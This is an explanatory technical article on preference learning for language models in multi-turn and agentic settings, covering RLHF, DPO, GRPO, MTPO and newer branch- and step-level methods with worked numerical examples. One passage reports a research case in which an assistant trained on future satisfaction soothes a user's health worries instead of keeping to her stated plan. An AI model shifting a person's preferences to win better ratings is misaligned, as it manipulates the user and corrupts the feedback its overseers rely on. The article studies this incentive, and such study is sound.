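# Preference learning when the model generates its own context

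## What preference learning assumes about its context

Preference learning trains a language model from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs like it more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places preference learning within "post-training", the stages that follow a model's initial training on web text. Comparisons suit goals that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even though few could give a formula for clarity.

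Researchers built the standard preference learning methods for a single exchange, in which a model answers a prompt and someone judges the answer. Context is everything the model conditions on when it produces its next output, including the prompt, earlier turns, tool results and notes. Models now often produce part of this context themselves. An assistant in the tenth turn of a conversation conditions on its nine earlier turns, an agent searching a company's files reads the results of its own searches, and a model with a notes file reads what it wrote last week. Some of the mathematics of preference learning still holds in these cases, and some does not. Working through the single exchange in full shows which parts still hold.

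### One prompt, two answers, one label

Take a support assistant for a railway company. A passenger writes: "My train never ran. Can I get my money back?" Call this prompt $x$. The model in training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi$, because it acts as a rule that gives every possible output a probability in each context; $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Two samples from it might be:

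- $y_1$: "Yes, you can claim the full fare."
- $y_2$: "Did you take a later train, or not travel at all?"

A labeller prefers $y_1$, and the dataset gains one row: the prompt, the winner $y_w = y_1$ and the loser $y_l = y_2$.

Where the prompt $x$ comes from matters as much as the label. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper, states the common assumption that each prompt is drawn independently from one distribution, $d_0$. In practice, $d_0$ is a list of prompts that doesn't change with the model's outputs. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to learn labellers' preferences and 31,000 to train the policy on those preferences.

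A label records which answer won and nothing about the margin. To get numbers out of labels, most methods adopt the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

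If the direct answer has reward 1.2 and the question has reward 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted share of labellers who pick the direct answer is 69%. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the difference, and so the prediction, unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone.

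A reward model is a network that learns $r$ from the labels. To build one, researchers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together, and adjust the weights to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. With the rewards above, the railway row contributes $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$, and it would contribute less if the preferred response's reward were further ahead. Lambert warns that such a model learns which answer is better than the alternative shown, and that answer may still be wrong. If the passenger took a later train and the company refunds only people who stayed at home, the labeller has rewarded a false statement.

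The last step trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, is normally the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over outputs sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ shifts weight to outputs that are improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and because an unrestrained policy can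 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now drop the penalty, since their rewards are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

### Why the normalizing term cancels

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The derivation takes five steps.

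Fix a prompt $x$. Writing out the divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Next, reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward, and divide by whatever number makes the result sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

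With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its arguments are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

This is exact and, as it stands, of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could output. The third step therefore runs the formula backwards and solves for the reward:

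$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, and in the fourth step the troublesome term appears once with each sign:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x)}_{=\,0}.$$

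Finally, put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace $\pi^*$ by the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative log-likelihood of the labels. With $\ell_\theta(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

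The railway numbers show the cancellation. If the two answers are the only possible outputs, the reference policy gives each probability 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$, then $Z(x) = 0.5\,e^{2.4} + 0.5\,e^{0.8} \approx 6.62$, and the optimal policy gives the direct answer probability 0.832 and the question 0.168. The scaled log-ratios are about 0.25 and −0.55. Each is lower than the original reward by $\beta \log Z(x) \approx 0.95$, so their difference is still 0.80.

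The DPO loss assumes that $y_w$ and $y_l$ continue the same $x$. If a response to $x$ is compared with a response to some other context $x'$, the term $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$ remains in the formula. Nobody can compute this term, and the DPO loss would silently set it to zero. This cannot happen in the tasks on which Rafailov and colleagues tested the method (controlling sentiment, summarizing, and single-turn dialogue). But two whole conversations share only their opening prompt. By the second turn the user has replied to different things, so the contexts and their normalizers differ. Multi-turn versions of the loss have to solve this problem.

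Many current systems use reinforcement learning instead, often with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. For example, four responses with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the group average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward for each prompt.

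### From one step to many

In decision theory, the setting described so far is called a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context, takes one action and receives feedback, and the action does not affect which context comes next. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual RLHF objective this way, with an added KL penalty. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this setting a degenerate decision process, with the prompt as its only state and a length of one step.

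The prompt $x$ can also be a conversation, and it often is. In the common practice Lambert describes, labellers usually compare only the final response of a conversation. If they compare responses at every turn, the conversation continues from the preferred one. Training then treats the transcript up to each turn as a single long prompt and computes the loss only on the response that follows. A model trained this way sees many long contexts, but the problem is still a bandit problem, because the earlier turns are fixed data and the loss does not account for how an output at turn three changed what the user wrote at turn four. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025), a survey of multi-turn work, makes the same distinction, classing a setting as static if the histories exist in advance and interactive if the next input depends on the model's response.

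The interactive setting requires a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which each action affects the situation for the next one. The state $s_t$ is the transcript so far, and the action $a_t$ is the model's next turn, meaning its full output before the next reply. The transition $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes that reply, which is added to the transcript. The reply to an agent need not come from a person. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of WebShop, a test environment for online shopping in which the model outputs a search or a click and the site returns the next page.

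| | Single exchange | Railway conversation | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | Everything said so far | The instruction, with all pages and actions so far |
| Action | The answer | The assistant's next message | A search or a click |
| Transition | None; the episode ends | The passenger's reply | The next page |
| Reward | Score of the answer | Whether the passenger files the right claim | Score from the shop environment |

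A trajectory $\tau$ is a whole episode, from first prompt to end, and a prefix is the part of it up to a given turn. A rollout is the act of running a policy from some context until the episode ends. The probability of a trajectory of $T$ turns is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \cdots \times \pi(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\, P(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

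For a single exchange, the product reduces to $d_0(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, and the context distribution $d_0$ does not depend on $\pi$. In a multi-turn conversation, the probability of every state after the first depends on $\pi$, so changing the policy also changes which transcripts it will have to continue. The KL penalty also depends on these states. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove that the divergence between two policies over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of their turn-by-turn divergences at the states visited by the policy in training. A penalty computed on stored transcripts measures drift at the states in those transcripts instead.

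Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so in a narrow sense a model builds its own context even within a single answer. Lang and colleagues show that their formulation covers this case. But the next state within a turn is only the old text plus one token, whereas between turns text enters that the model did not write and cannot fully predict.

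The transcript also leaves out facts that the assistant doesn't know, such as whether the passenger travelled. Zhang and colleagues therefore model agent tasks as partially observed processes, in which the policy acts on observations emitted by a hidden state of the world. The history of observations and actions then serves as the state, as long as it fits in the model's input window. Li and colleagues point out that a long interaction eventually outgrows this window and must then be cut, summarized or stored.

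To judge a single turn inside such a process, one needs its Q-value, the expected final reward after taking action $a$ in context $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{final reward} \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi\big].$$

Suppose the railway refunds the full fare only to people who did not travel, half of those who write in did travel, and the reward is 1 if the passenger ends up with the right claim and 0 otherwise. The confident "yes" is right half the time, so if the passenger then leaves, its Q-value is 0.5. The Q-value of the question depends on how well the policy handles the passenger's reply. It is 0.9 under a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and 0.4 under an early version that succeeds four times in ten, so in the same context the question is better than the direct answer under the first policy and worse under the second.

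Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them and off-policy if anything else did, such as an earlier version, a different model or a person. Lambert notes that DPO is off-policy by default, while GRPO and its relatives are on-policy in their derivation but usually a little off-policy in practice. In single exchanges the distinction applies only to responses, since every policy faces the same prompts. In conversations, the context can be off-policy even when the responses are on-policy. For example, a team can sample responses from the current policy but have them continue a logged prefix, a stretch of stored conversation that another policy or a person helped to produce. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, call training on such histories "static context" reinforcement learning, as opposed to interactive reinforcement learning,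 where the policy's own behaviour generates the histories.

### Three assumptions that fail

The bandit formulation treats the distribution of contexts as fixed, so prompts keep coming from $d_0$ whatever the policy does. Wang and colleagues use a mathematics tutor trained on records of flawless expert lessons to illustrate how this assumption can fail. In use, the tutor makes a small slip in its first turn. The student objects or gets confused, and the transcript no longer resembles anything in the records, because the experts never had to recover from a mistake. The tutor is then prone to further errors, each of which takes the transcript further from the records. The paper offers this as an illustration rather than an experiment, but supports it with a worst-case bound under which the harm from this context shift grows with the length of the conversation.

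Preference learning also assumes that a label on a turn means the same thing whatever happens later. Lang and colleagues object that it often can't, because a rater choosing between an immediate answer and a request for details doesn't know which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. They also give the example of a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake in isolation but like good strategy once the negotiation is finished. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a way to delay the judgment by having simulated users reply to each clarifying question. The preference goes to whichever opening leads to the answer those users expected, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. The resulting label is better informed, but it also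 depends on the model that answered after the question, so it can go out of date when that model changes.

The remaining assumption is that the judge stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction can do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan. Alice ends up sincerely content and her final rating is honest, but the Alice who made the request might be horrified by it. The paper writes the reward function as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything about the person that affects her evaluation, and an action can change $\theta$ as well as the transcript. This argument is about incentives and rests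 on a constructed case. There is even less evidence about paid labellers, and Lambert lists whether repeated labelling shifts a person's own preferences as an open question in the field.

The assumptions can fail separately. A coding agent scored only by a set of tests produces its own context, and its early edits are hard to score before the program runs, but the tests don't change. An assistant that gives the same person one self-contained answer a day has a trivial transcript and no later turns, but over a year it may well change what that person considers a good answer.

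### Three time scales

Within an episode, the model creates its own context by adding to the transcript. This happens over seconds or hours, while the model's weights stay the same. If the railway assistant wrongly writes in turn two that the passenger did not travel, that statement is still part of the state at turn nine unless somebody corrects it.

Memory carries the effect across episodes. An assistant that keeps notes may record in March that a customer likes short, informal replies, and that note is still in the context in June when she asks for a formal letter of complaint. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models with persistent memory apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit. Three annotators labeled each case, and the final dataset keeps only cases on which all three agreed. The dropped cases include some where people disagreed about whether a distinctive formatting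 style belongs in formal writing. The benchmark covers how a model uses memory, but a policy that also writes the notes determines what is in memory. The first state of an episode then depends on what $\pi$ did in earlier episodes rather than coming from a fixed $d_0$, and a reward given at the end of one conversation cannot reflect how a note affects the next.

The slowest way a model influences its own context is through training. By Lambert's account, the leading models go through many rounds of post-training, a typical small contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. When labellers compare outputs from the latest version, each round's policy generates the responses that are labelled for the next round. Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary use, as when ChatGPT shows someone two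 answers and asks them to choose, and people bring a system the requests it has handled well before. The prompts, the responses and the people who judge them can therefore all change between rounds, and no single round's loss represents this retraining loop. Rolling out a policy to the end of a conversation shows how it affects its own transcript but can't predict what users will ask next month.

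## Comparing single turns, branches or whole conversations

A judge of conversations can compare two candidates for the next turn, two continuations of the same prefix, or two whole conversations that share only their opening prompt. Turn comparisons cost the least to collect, but the judge doesn't see the user's reply, so the labels can be wrong about anything that depends on it. Longer comparisons include the reply, but they cost more and their results depend more on chance.

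### What each comparison costs and teaches

Suppose the railway passenger writes at turn three that the 8:15 never ran. For a turn comparison, the team samples two replies from the policy, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one. The conversation doesn't have to be continued. These labels work well for faults visible in the reply itself, such as a misquoted refund rule, a rude tone or a badly formed database query. But when a reply's value depends on what happens next, the judge has to guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* suggests that annotators then tend to favour complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions.

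In a branch comparison, the conversation continues from each reply, usually to the end, and the judge compares the results. This takes at least two rollouts per pair and a way to return to turn three. A software environment can often restore a saved state, but a real passenger would remember the first reply, so branching in dialogue usually needs a simulated user. The passengers in the two branches may also behave differently by chance, but with enough rollouts, the label reflects the difference between the two replies' Q-values under whichever policy wrote the continuations. It doesn't measure whether the conversation should have reached that prefix.

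Comparing whole conversations requires no saved state and covers qualities that no single turn has, such as consistency from start to finish. But the judge has much more to read, and the label is a single bit for the entire transcript. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong et al., 2025), a study of agents that negotiate and cooperate in simulated social situations, identifies two resulting sources of noise. Training lowers the probability of the good turns in a losing conversation along with the bad ones, and a conversation may win only because the other party happened to behave differently.

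People also agree less about longer material, though the measured gap is modest. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Among crowd workers labelling mathematics cases, kappa was 0.73 for single turns and 0.67 for multi-turn conversations. The average gap over all subjects and labelling stages was 0.05. These annotators were classifying risks rather than choosing between conversations, so the gap for preferences could differ. In *InterMT* (2025), which collected preferences over conversations with text and images, crowd workers rated individual turns before the whole conversation, and this protocol raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points. *PAWS* (2026) compares only short segments of fixed length, on the grounds that reliable human preferences are hard to get for long trajectories.

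In principle, labels on whole trajectories can replace labels on steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between trajectories as a form of outcome supervision, in which the learner sees only a result for the whole trajectory. According to the summary of its finding in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), if stored data cover what the candidate policies would do, learning from them with outcome labels instead of step labels increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that outcome labels require about 6.7 times as many examples as step labels for a chain of 20 reasoning steps, and 21.7 times as many for 100.

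*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) similarly found that, on mathematics problems, reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every data size. But a step in a calculation is right or wrong regardless of what follows, which is often not true of a turn in a conversation.

The judge can also compare one stretch of text while training applies to another. To build training pairs, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o find the faulty turn in a poor conversation, sampled five new conversations from just before that turn, and kept the best one if it beat the original. GPT-4o then picked out the segment responsible for the higher score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only imitated expert conversations scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goal when it talked to a copy of itself. Training on the segments raised this to 8.56. Training on only the first differing turn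 of the same pairs gave 7.95, although those labels also came from the outcome of the whole conversation. Training on whole conversations sampled from scratch gave 8.29. The scores come from a single test run rated by a language model, but they suggest that a label based on the outcome of a whole conversation loses much of its value if training applies it to only one turn of a longer strategy.

### When the correct label changes

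In the railway example, the value of a clarifying question depended on how well the policy used the reply. If the extra turn carries a penalty of 0.1, answering at once still succeeds with probability 0.5, while asking first succeeds with probability $p$ and has a value of $p - 0.1$.

For an early policy with $p = 0.55$, asking is worth 0.45, and the direct answer is better. After more training, $p$ rises to 0.9, asking is worth 0.80, and the question is better. The correct label flips at $p = 0.6$, although the passenger still wants the same thing and the judge applies the same standard. Training on a label from the early policy can delay the flip, because it makes questions rarer and gives the policy less practice with the replies that would have raised $p$.

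Chance can make a label wrong even when the policy is fixed. If $p = 0.9$ and each branch is run once, asking scores higher only when the question succeeds and the direct answer fails, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If both succeed or both fail, the direct answer scores higher because asking carries a penalty for the extra turn. So 55% of these labels favour the worse action, and collecting more of them does not reduce that share. Averaging five independent runs of each branch before comparing raises the share of correct labels to about 88%. Random replies can also bias the training loss, which is covered in the section on losses.

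*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* measures how much it helps to base preference labels on the outcome of a conversation. It compares models trained with DPO on pairs of clarifying questions, where only the source of the labels differs. One set of labels came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other came from the simulated-user outcomes described earlier, averaged over all users. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

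| Base model | Before preference training | Single-turn labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Part of the advantage may come from better information rather than from looking further ahead in the conversation, since the outcome labels used each user's known answer and the general-purpose reward model did not. The study also used a separate model to answer after the clarification. When a single merged model both asked and answered, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points, so the same training in asking questions helped less when the answering model was weaker.

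### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

In 2024, Lang and colleagues built a reinforcement learning algorithm on whole-conversation comparisons and called it Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). It needs no reward function. A reward gives every conversation one score, which forces preferences to be transitive: if judges prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. MTPO works directly with $P(s_T \succ \pi')$, the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation $s_T$ to one that a comparison policy $\pi'$ produces from the same opening prompt. In the notation used so far, its Q-value is

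$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(s_T \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\, s_t, a_t, \text{ then } \pi\Big].$$

The policy $\pi$ continues from the current state $s_t$, but $\pi'$ starts again from the first state. Lang and colleagues explain that a good policy should beat every alternative, including those that would never have reached $s_t$. Suppose the railway assistant has wrongly promised a refund. Retracting the promise may be the best next turn, but the conversation should still lose to one in which the assistant never made it. If $\pi'$ also started after the promise, a policy playing against itself would win half the time from there, as it would from any other state. The state after the promise would then have the same value as the state after a sensible question, so the value could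 not guide the earlier turn.

Training proceeds by self-play, with the current policy $\pi_k$ in both roles. Each iteration updates every state by the rule

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}\; \pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\; e^{\eta_k Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference and to its predecessor, and the last raises the probability of actions that lead to winning conversations. If two actions are equally likely under both earlier policies, have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the step size is 1, the better action's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Local updates of this kind are enough because, as Lang and colleagues prove, the difference between two policies' whole-conversation preferences equals a sum of local differences over the states visited.

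The process converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time after accounting for the KL penalties. The paper bounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and $\pi_k$ by a constant divided by $k+1$, and the constant grows with the number of turns. This guarantee assumes exact Q-values and a separate probability for every action in every state. The language-model version estimates the Q-values with a second network and drops the term that keeps each policy near its predecessor, so the theorem motivates this version but does not apply to it. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) continues this game-theoretic approach but uses an update based on optimistic online gradient descent.

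#### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue to test MTPO. In it, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without being told how the student prefers to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the initial conversations, and the team fine-tuned smaller T5 models on them to play both parts. Gemini also supplied the preference labels, using written criteria such as clear presentation and encouragement of questions.

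The team built two single-turn baselines. In single-turn-reward, the judge saw two candidate responses at the same turn and rated them by their likely effect on the overall conversation. In single-turn-value, the conversation continued to the end from each response and the judge compared the finished conversations, so it counts here as a branch comparison. A third baseline, multi-turn RLHF, learned from whole conversations, as MTPO did, but through a fixed Bradley-Terry reward model.

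The first round of tests used Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model, as the judge. MTPO-τ, a variant that mixes the current policy with the reference policy during self-play, beat RLHF on single-turn-reward labels in 64.6% of comparisons and RLHF on single-turn-value labels in 63.4%. Playing out the branches to get value labels brought no benefit, since the policy trained on them won only 48.5% of its comparisons with the policy trained on reward labels. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a policy's value become biased once training changes the policy, as with the flip in the clarifying-question example. They also point out that labels on a shared path rank only local choices, so they can't be used to compare that path with others.

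Gemini Ultra then judged the strongest candidates on 1,000 conversations each. The table shows how often MTPO-τ won.

| Opponent | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The single-turn opponent in this table learned from the single-turn-reward labels, so the 95.1% does not measure an advantage over branch labels. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 82.0% of comparisons with the larger model, against 54.8% with the smaller one, so much of the gap at the larger size came from the longer comparison alone. All the judges were language models, and the final judge was the same model that supplied the training preferences. The experiment therefore shows that MTPO satisfies Gemini's criteria better, but it did not test whether human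 students learn more.

The Car Dealer experiment has a more objective score, the price at which a dealer model sells a car to a simulated customer. Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to this score reached 58.4. MTPO, which was trained only on preferences computed from prices, reached 57.1. When trained on a stored set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. This gap is surprising because the preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model, the kind that RLHF assumes. Lang and colleagues suggest that a model of preferences may generalize better than a model of rewards, but they did not test that explanation separately.

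### Branch and step data for agents

MTPO samples two new conversations for every comparison, which takes a lot of compute when agents work through long tasks. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead build their pairs in advance or reuse stored trajectories. These methods differ in what generates the steps after the compared action, and in how long that continuation runs.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which combines comparisons of three lengths. HPL starts with expert trajectories from GPT-4o and a model fine-tuned to imitate them. A frozen copy of this model generates the losing side of each pair: a whole trajectory from the same instruction, a new remainder from each step of the expert's trajectory, or a short group of actions from the same context. A group is a subtask, such as walking to the fridge,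 opening it and taking an apple. In the best variant, GPT-4o divides the trajectories into groups. HPL then uses five rollouts by the frozen copy to estimate how promising the situation is after each group. Training starts with pairs of short groups that are easy to tell apart.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with HPL averaged 67.3 across text-based household tasks, online shopping and database queries. ETO, which compares only whole trajectories, averaged 63.5, and IPR, which compares what follows each step, averaged 63.8. Removing the group comparisons from HPL hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds of comparison.

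Gao and colleagues also prove that groups of moderate length reduce variance while adding little bias. The proof relies on a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, but the benchmarks give a single reward at the end, and the paper describes them with $\gamma$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerated bias of 0.1, the paper's formula gives a group length of more than 500 steps, while the method's fixed-size variant uses groups of three, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

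In HPL, the rollouts measure what the starting policy can do, and those estimates stay in the dataset while the policy improves. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) instead refreshes the losing actions over five rounds. At each state in an expert trajectory, the policy in training proposes four actions. The method discards any equivalent to the expert's, then treats the most probable of the rest as the loser and the expert's action as the winner. It never executes the losing actions. Training also includes ordinary imitation of the expert, and it shows the same decisions in several formats so that the model doesn't learn to prefer one notation.

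On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated shop customers, Agentic-DPO raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7% with imitation alone to 41.4%. GRPO, which ran full conversations during training, reached 40.0%, a difference within the noise. A training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with imitation, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. Imitation with the extra formats reached only 23.8%, so the formats contributed little here. They mattered more on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, where the formats alone raised a 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 83.4% and adding the preference pairs raised it to 90.9%.

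Agentic-DPO labels an action that differs from the expert's a loser without checking whether it works just as well. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) test such actions in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. Their method restores a state from the middle of a successful trajectory, has a 122-billion-parameter expert model propose different actions, and lets the expert finish the task after each one. The environment then labels each branch a success or a failure. Pairs of a success and a failure train the policy as in DPO. For pairs of two successes, the loss sets a target ratio between their probabilities instead of picking a winner. If the reference policy splits its probability 80 to 20 between two successful actions, the default target is about 67 to 33, so the less common action becomes more likely.

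Even with ordinary DPO, branching from restored states instead of pairing separate runs raised success from 0.78 to 0.94 on BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the agent can change the rules. Of the pairs from separate runs, 79.3% diverged in the first fifth of the trajectory, while 56.4% of the branched pairs diverged at the midpoint or later. Policies trained on the same branches averaged 0.76 over three benchmarks with the new loss and 0.68 with DPO. When one action in a successful run was forcibly changed, the policy trained with the new loss still finished the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. The method needs environments that can return exactly to an earlier state, and the tests involved no users.

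The large expert also creates a version of the clarifying-question problem. If, after asking a question, the expert succeeds with probability 0.9 but the small policy being trained succeeds with probability 0.55, the expert's branches will favour asking, even though the small policy would do better to answer immediately.

Building preference pairs from logs takes fewer resources. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, takes a successful and a failed run by the same agent on the same task and looks for the turn where they diverge. The method first searches the successful run for a point that resembles the failed run's state, with the same customer or booking record, the same kind of pending goal and at least 40% overlap in known facts. If there is none, it compares the two transcripts message by message. The successful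 run's action is then labeled as preferred and the failed run's action as rejected, both in the context of the successful run.

An early difference between a successful run and a failed one may not be what caused the failure. Tang therefore checked candidate pairs against the benchmark's record of correct actions and discarded those where the successful run had already made an error or the losing action was correct. This removed 57% of candidates in the retail domain and 26% in the airline domain. Without such a record, many of those pairs would have been used in training with misleading labels.

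On the 375 tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a planning aid called ToolGraph raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and training on the final set of 161 pairs raised it to 0.355. The 0.017 gain from training is small, and because the pairs came from the same tasks as the test, it doesn't show improvement on new ones. An earlier version was trained on pairs without ToolGraph's planning prompt but then run with the prompt, and its reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The prompt is also part of the context, so leaving it out can make the pairs a poor match for the conditions in which the model is used.

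| Method | Source of the shared context | What follows the compared action | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Preference Learning | Expert trajectories | The task runs to the end | A frozen copy of the starting policy |
| Agentic-DPO | Expert trajectories | Nothing, for the losing action | The current policy proposes one action |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | Successful trajectories | The task runs to the end | A larger expert model |
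| Divergence-point learning | The agent's own successful runs | The rest of each logged run | The agent at the time of logging |

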